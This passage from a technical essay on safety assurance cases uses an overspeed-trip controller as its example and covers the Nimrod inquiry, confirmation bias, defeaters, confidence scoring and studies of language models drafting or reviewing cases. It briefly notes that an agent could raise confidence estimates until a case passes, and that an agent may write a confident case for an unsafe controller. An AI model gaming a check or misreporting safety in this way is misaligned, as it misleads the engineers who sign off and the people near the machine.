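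The edit also removes a property that probably nobody had written down. Under the old rule, high samples on either side of a gap could never add up to three. Now two high samples, a minute of invalid ones and a single noisy reading will stop the motor, even if the shaft slowed down long before that reading. Neither method would detect this, because the property wasn't on the list. A developer could find it by running the old and new versions on the same million sequences, including some with long runs of invalid samples, and asking an engineer whether each kind of difference is acceptable.

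## Who writes the argument and who reviews it

An assurance case can have up-to-date evidence for every claim and still reach a false conclusion if its writers took that conclusion for granted. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturers had finished the aircraft's safety case about 18 months earlier.

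### The case against assurance cases

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that it had missed obvious dangers. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalls that none of the people who operated the aircraft helped to write the safety case, and that it was signed off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

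According to the inquiry report quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise because people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years. The report concludes that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

Haddon-Cave saw the same habit in other military safety cases. The people who wrote them argued that the equipment was safe instead of asking why it might not be, and auditors checked the process, not the argument. He also warned that Goal Structuring Notation can encourage this habit, because the diagram starts from the conclusion, and that people find false comfort in a complicated drawing.

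Nancy Leveson of MIT, probably the best-known critic of safety cases, argues more generally that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will read unclear evidence in its favour. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the main problems she identifies. For the overspeed trip, an engineer who has to show that the contactor opens in time will collect timing results and may never ask what could close it again. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and cites research suggesting that a case free of this bias may be impossible to produce.

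The bias might also affect regulators. In a 2014 mailing-list exchange, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's view that a safety case leads regulators to think like the developer when they should act as adversaries. Ladkin asked in reply why, if so, the engineers who check civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. That is a fair question, but we can't tell how biased those engineers are from aviation's good safety record, because other safeguards may compensate for any bias.

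Faulty reasoning also gets into finished cases. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three real safety cases in 2006 and found fallacies in all of them. Whatever review took place had not removed the fallacies. The systems may still have been safe, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

There is little experimental evidence that assurance cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms, such as the claim that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they take confirmation bias seriously. They also point out that the effectiveness of most other safety activities is an open question.

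An experiment to test directly whether assurance cases reduce serious accidents would require thousands of systems. If one system in 100 has a serious accident and assurance cases halve that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 systems with a case and 4,700 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A more practical experiment would plant faults in a design and measure whether reviewers find more of them when they receive an argument along with the design.

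### Looking for reasons to doubt

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable", but recommended making them shorter and writing them in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases". The Ministry of Defence later rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues. The name probably matters less than whether anyone is responsible for finding out what is wrong.

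Eliminative argumentation builds that search into the method. Authors list the defeaters for each claim and gain confidence in the claim as they eliminate them. Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also requires authors to record defeaters and how they resolved them. Under this method, the supporting claims, if true, should establish the claim above them, and authors should explicitly assess how much each item of evidence proves. They must state any remaining doubts in the case.

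Goal Structuring Notation now also has symbols for challenges, called defeaters. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar et al., 2025) describes the two types. A rebutting defeater is an argument against a claim. An undercutting defeater is a further fact that weakens the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true.

### A defeater against the overspeed trip

Suppose the case includes the claim that the program gives the command to open within 20 ms of the third high sample. The evidence is 5,000 timing tests, the slowest of which took 14 ms. A reviewer raises this defeater: "The testers had unplugged the network cable. In service, incoming messages interrupt the trip routine and delay the command."

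This is an undercutting defeater, because all 5,000 results could be genuine and the claim could still be false. Running the same tests again would not answer it. The developer instead has an engineer analyse the program, who finds that:

- the command takes at most 15 ms without interruptions;
- handling a message takes 2 ms;
- messages arrive at least 10 ms apart.

At most two messages can then interrupt the routine before it finishes, so the command comes within 15 + 2 × 2 = 19 ms. The analysis resolves the defeater and becomes part of the evidence.

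The reviewer can now challenge the answer by pointing out that a faulty device on the network might send a message every 2 ms, which would keep the processor permanently busy and stop the trip from working at all. The developer changes the program so that it ignores the network for 10 ms after each message, and a tester confirms this by flooding the controller with messages. The defeater has improved the product as well as the argument. If the developer instead decides that such a flood is too unlikely to matter, the case should record that judgment as a remaining doubt, with the reason for accepting it.

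The weakness of this approach is that authors may list only the doubts they can answer. Fifty resolved defeaters are poor evidence if nobody considered the network. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that outsiders help look for doubts, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. Their paper is about cases for AI models, but developers of ordinary software have similar blind spots.

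Independent review has practical limits too. Yu and colleagues describe a four-stage process by Tim Kelly of the University of York, in which reviewers work out what the argument is, check that it is well formed, check that it contains enough to be understood, and finally try to defeat it. An air traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may comment mainly on its presentation and never properly try to defeat it.

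### Putting a number on confidence

A manager who reads the case may still want to know how confident to be in the top claim. Suppose a reviewer has 95% confidence in each of the six claims for the overspeed trip, C1 to C6, and the top claim needs all of them. If the six claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If they are not, the reviewer can add the six 5% doubts to get 30%, so confidence is at least 70%.

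Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to a fragment of a safety case with seven components. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment's main claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. They expect whole cases to be harder still, although separate lines of argument for the same claim could help. Few people could justify 99.3% rather than 99% for a claim like C4, that the checkers did not repeat the author's mistakes. Barrett and colleagues still found that trying to produce the numbers can improve a case.

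More elaborate methods let the author give each claim a weight and set rules for combining them. Graydon and Holloway reviewed such proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered one example with a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could also give implausible answers.

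A plain average, which is cruder than the published methods, shows how this can happen. If a reviewer has 99% confidence in five of the claims and none in C2, the claim that the requirements are right, the average is still 82.5%, even though the argument has failed. Adding up the doubts avoids this particular mistake, because a doubt of 100% about C2 reduces the guaranteed minimum to zero.

Cost is another objection. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated the work for three methods on an argument with about 350 elements, close to the average of six published cases. One method uses Bayesian networks, one uses Dempster-Shafer theory (a generalisation of probability), and the third, Certus, is their own and mostly uses verbal levels of belief. The table shows the results:

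| Method | Decisions if the user sets everything | Decisions with sensible defaults | Hours with defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

Diemert and Weber modelled these figures without timing anyone using the methods. They assumed five minutes for each judgment about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine. The argument has 132 items of evidence, so judging evidence accounts for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. The Dempster-Shafer method takes twice as long mainly because it needs two judgments per item. Five minutes may be enough to confirm that somebody approved a document, but not to decide whether the timing analysis of the overspeed trip is right. At an hour per item, Certus would take about 134 hours.

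A number is most useful for comparing doubts within one case, for example when deciding whether an engineer should spend the next week on C2 or C4. It is much less suitable as a pass mark, because an author who needs 95% can raise a few estimates until the calculation gives that result, and an agent could do this in seconds.

### Agents that draft the argument

An agent that writes code can also write the assurance case for it. This creates a new form of confirmation bias, because a request to "write a safety case for this controller" already assumes that the controller is safe.

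In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that language models are suited to these tasks. They found 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed generating arguments, six proposed generating defeaters, and four proposed translating parts of an argument into formal logic; some proposed more than one of these uses. Only eight described a study of whether the idea worked.

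Some of those studies tested a model's knowledge of notation, asking, for example, whether one element can have several others beneath it. The answers are in online manuals, so a good score is weak evidence that the model can build a sound argument. Other studies compared a model's output with a human example. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 statements about CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and its answers fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had found. But the example predated the model's training data, so the model might have seen it. Most examples were also small and academic, and omitted much of what a real certification needs.

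Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the studies had demonstrated efficacy. Models have improved greatly since then, but a study that measures resemblance to a textbook example would not demonstrate efficacy even with a stronger model. They also doubted that there was much money to save, because thinking through a safety argument costs more than typing it.

Later studies have measured more, mostly with models that are now old. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared human cases with versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o from two earlier datasets. They matched the elements of each pair and then compared the links between them:

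| Dataset | Human cases | Model-written cases | Human elements matched | Agreement on links (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 2 | 32 | 99% | 0.18 |
| Odu and colleagues | 5 | 185 | 75% | 0.50 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the model captured content more reliably than structure. The result for content looks doubtful because their definition of a match sets no minimum similarity. The average similarity of the texts was only 0.04 to 0.11, so the high percentages may mainly reflect how many elements each case had. The result for links is also hard to interpret, because the original data contained no links for the model-written cases and the researchers had GPT-4o add them afterwards. If the model does handle links poorly, that is a serious weakness, since the links show how the evidence supports the claim.

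Drafts improve if the model has to work from a project's own documents. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), which describes a system for cases under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, warns that most other approaches rely on what the model learned in training. Arguments written that way follow the notation but can be unsound or wrong about the product. For the overspeed trip, such a draft might cite "sensor calibration records" because similar cases usually do, even if nobody calibrated the sensor.

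### Agents that challenge and judge it

Proposing defeaters is a more promising job for a model, since a false suggestion takes a reviewer a few minutes to dismiss, while a good one may expose a real fault. But good suggestions are hard to identify. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 171 model-written defeaters for two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it stated what was wrong, where in the argument, and why.

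The experts often disagreed. For cruise control, they gave the same score to the "why" part of 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Since both gave high scores to most defeaters, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is

(0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The highest kappa for any part in either case was 0.44.

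Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the scores, using the defeaters on which the experts had agreed. It averaged 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The program is more consistent than two people, but it learned what those two people tended to like. Neither the experts' scores nor the program's show whether a defeater is true, so for the network defeater, somebody still has to check whether the cable was unplugged.

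Models can also review a whole argument. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, put the rules into prompts, and had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. The researchers rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, ahead of GPT-4.1. The models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to act on, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. The ratings describe how good the reviews were to read and don't measure how many of an argument's flaws they found.

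A developer could measure that directly by planting flaws. For the overspeed trip, an engineer could prepare 20 versions of the case, each with one false warrant or one test report from the wrong version of the program, and count how many the reviewing model finds. The developer should also test the drafting agent by giving it a controller that never resets its count. If the agent still writes a confident case, its case for the real controller provides very little evidence that the controller is safe.

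### What reviewers of a draft stop looking for

Most companies will probably have an agent write the draft and a person check it. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that this can leave a worse safety analysis than the person would have produced alone. The "shadow" is the set of problems that the person fails to consider because of the draft. Siddique describes four causes:

- The draft defines what counts as a relevant problem, and other kinds become harder to think of.
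- Checking what is on the page takes up the time for finding what is missing.
- People doubt a concern of their own if the AI did not raise it.
- Managers who see a draft appear in minutes shorten the schedule.

An agent might list a failed sensor, a slow program and a stuck contactor as ways the overspeed trip could fail. A reviewer could check all three carefully and never ask whether the motor might restart while a technician has a hand near the shaft.

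Siddique turns this into a formula. Suppose a person working alone finds a share *h* of the safety issues and the AI finds a share *a*. If the person reviews the AI's draft, together they find

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*

where *s* is the fraction of the person's ability that survives the four effects. Siddique sets *h* at 85% and *a* at 65%, and multiplies the four effects to get *s* = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. The result is 68%, well below the 85% that the person would have found alone. The table compares this with other ways of working:

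| Who does what | Issues found in the model |
|---|---|
| One person works alone | 85% |
| The AI drafts and a person reviews | 68% |
| Three people and the AI work separately, then combine their results | 88% |
| A person does the analysis and the AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| A person does the analysis first and the AI then looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique says the inputs are plausible illustrations, so none of these percentages is a measurement. For the most influential input, 0.3, Siddique assumes that a reviewer who spends 30% of the time looking for new problems keeps only 30% of the ability to find them. People usually find the most obvious problems early, so the true loss may be much smaller.

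The AI's ability matters just as much. According to the formula, a person reviewing the AI's draft finds as many issues as they would alone once the AI finds about 84% of the issues by itself. Siddique gives this threshold as 74%, which does not fit the formula. A strong enough model could exceed either figure, and the person and AI together would then find more issues than the person alone. They would still miss the issues that neither was likely to notice.

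Some of the psychology behind the model rests on measurements, though from other fields. Siddique cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The proposal to let the person go first is also easy to try. An engineer could spend a morning listing the ways the overspeed trip might fail before asking the agent what is missing.

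Part of the benefit of an assurance case may come from writing the argument. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, distinguishes people who produce good cases despite the struggle from those who produce them because of it. An engineer might discover a network problem while trying to explain why 5,000 tests are enough, and would lose that chance if an agent wrote the explanation in ten seconds. Bloomfield also expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, will one day have to justify not using it.

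### Who signs

An assurance case is meant to help somebody decide whether to put a system into service. NCC Group (2024) suggests that the evaluator's summary should begin "On the basis of this case" and then state "I judge the proposed system to be" adequately safe, or unsafe. The evaluator has to be a person, because an agent cannot lose a licence or be taken to court.

MOD's *SMP12* (2007), a procedure since withdrawn, separated writing a safety case report from reviewing and authorising it. The project team or a contractor could write the report, and stakeholders then reviewed it against their own knowledge before recommending it for authorisation. After the Nimrod inquiry, the ministry also agreed to set up a new structure of "duty holders", senior people with personal responsibility for safety. *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) counts this among the 80 of its 84 recommendations that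 the ministry accepted.

The records that coding agents leave give such a person little protection. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the documentation of four coding tools with 18 policy documents from seven providers. The terms generally make the user responsible for checking the output, but Farrag and Saber found no record in the documents they collected that would show the user had done so. An approval shows that someone with authority pressed a button, but not what that person understood. Cursor's terms require the user to evaluate its suggestions, while its documentation describes a feature that evaluates changes itself and records the result as an approval. Other readers refuted five of the study's eight claims that something was missing from the documents, so a suitable record may exist, but a safety project should create its own anyway.

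The person who signs does not need to have read every line of code or be able to write the proofs. For the overspeed trip, they should be able to explain, without the agent's help:

- why the limit is 3,600 rpm, and when the 50 ms begin;
- why the proof, the timing analysis and the contactor tests are enough together, and what each would miss alone;
- which assumptions have no evidence behind them;
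- which defeaters remain open, and what would happen to the motor if one of them were true;
- which parts of the code and the case an agent wrote, and who checked them.

A colleague can test in half an hour whether the signatory understands the assurance case by asking what discovery would make them withdraw their signature. An informed answer might be "a second routine that can close the contactor". Anyone who can only say that every item is marked green should not sign.
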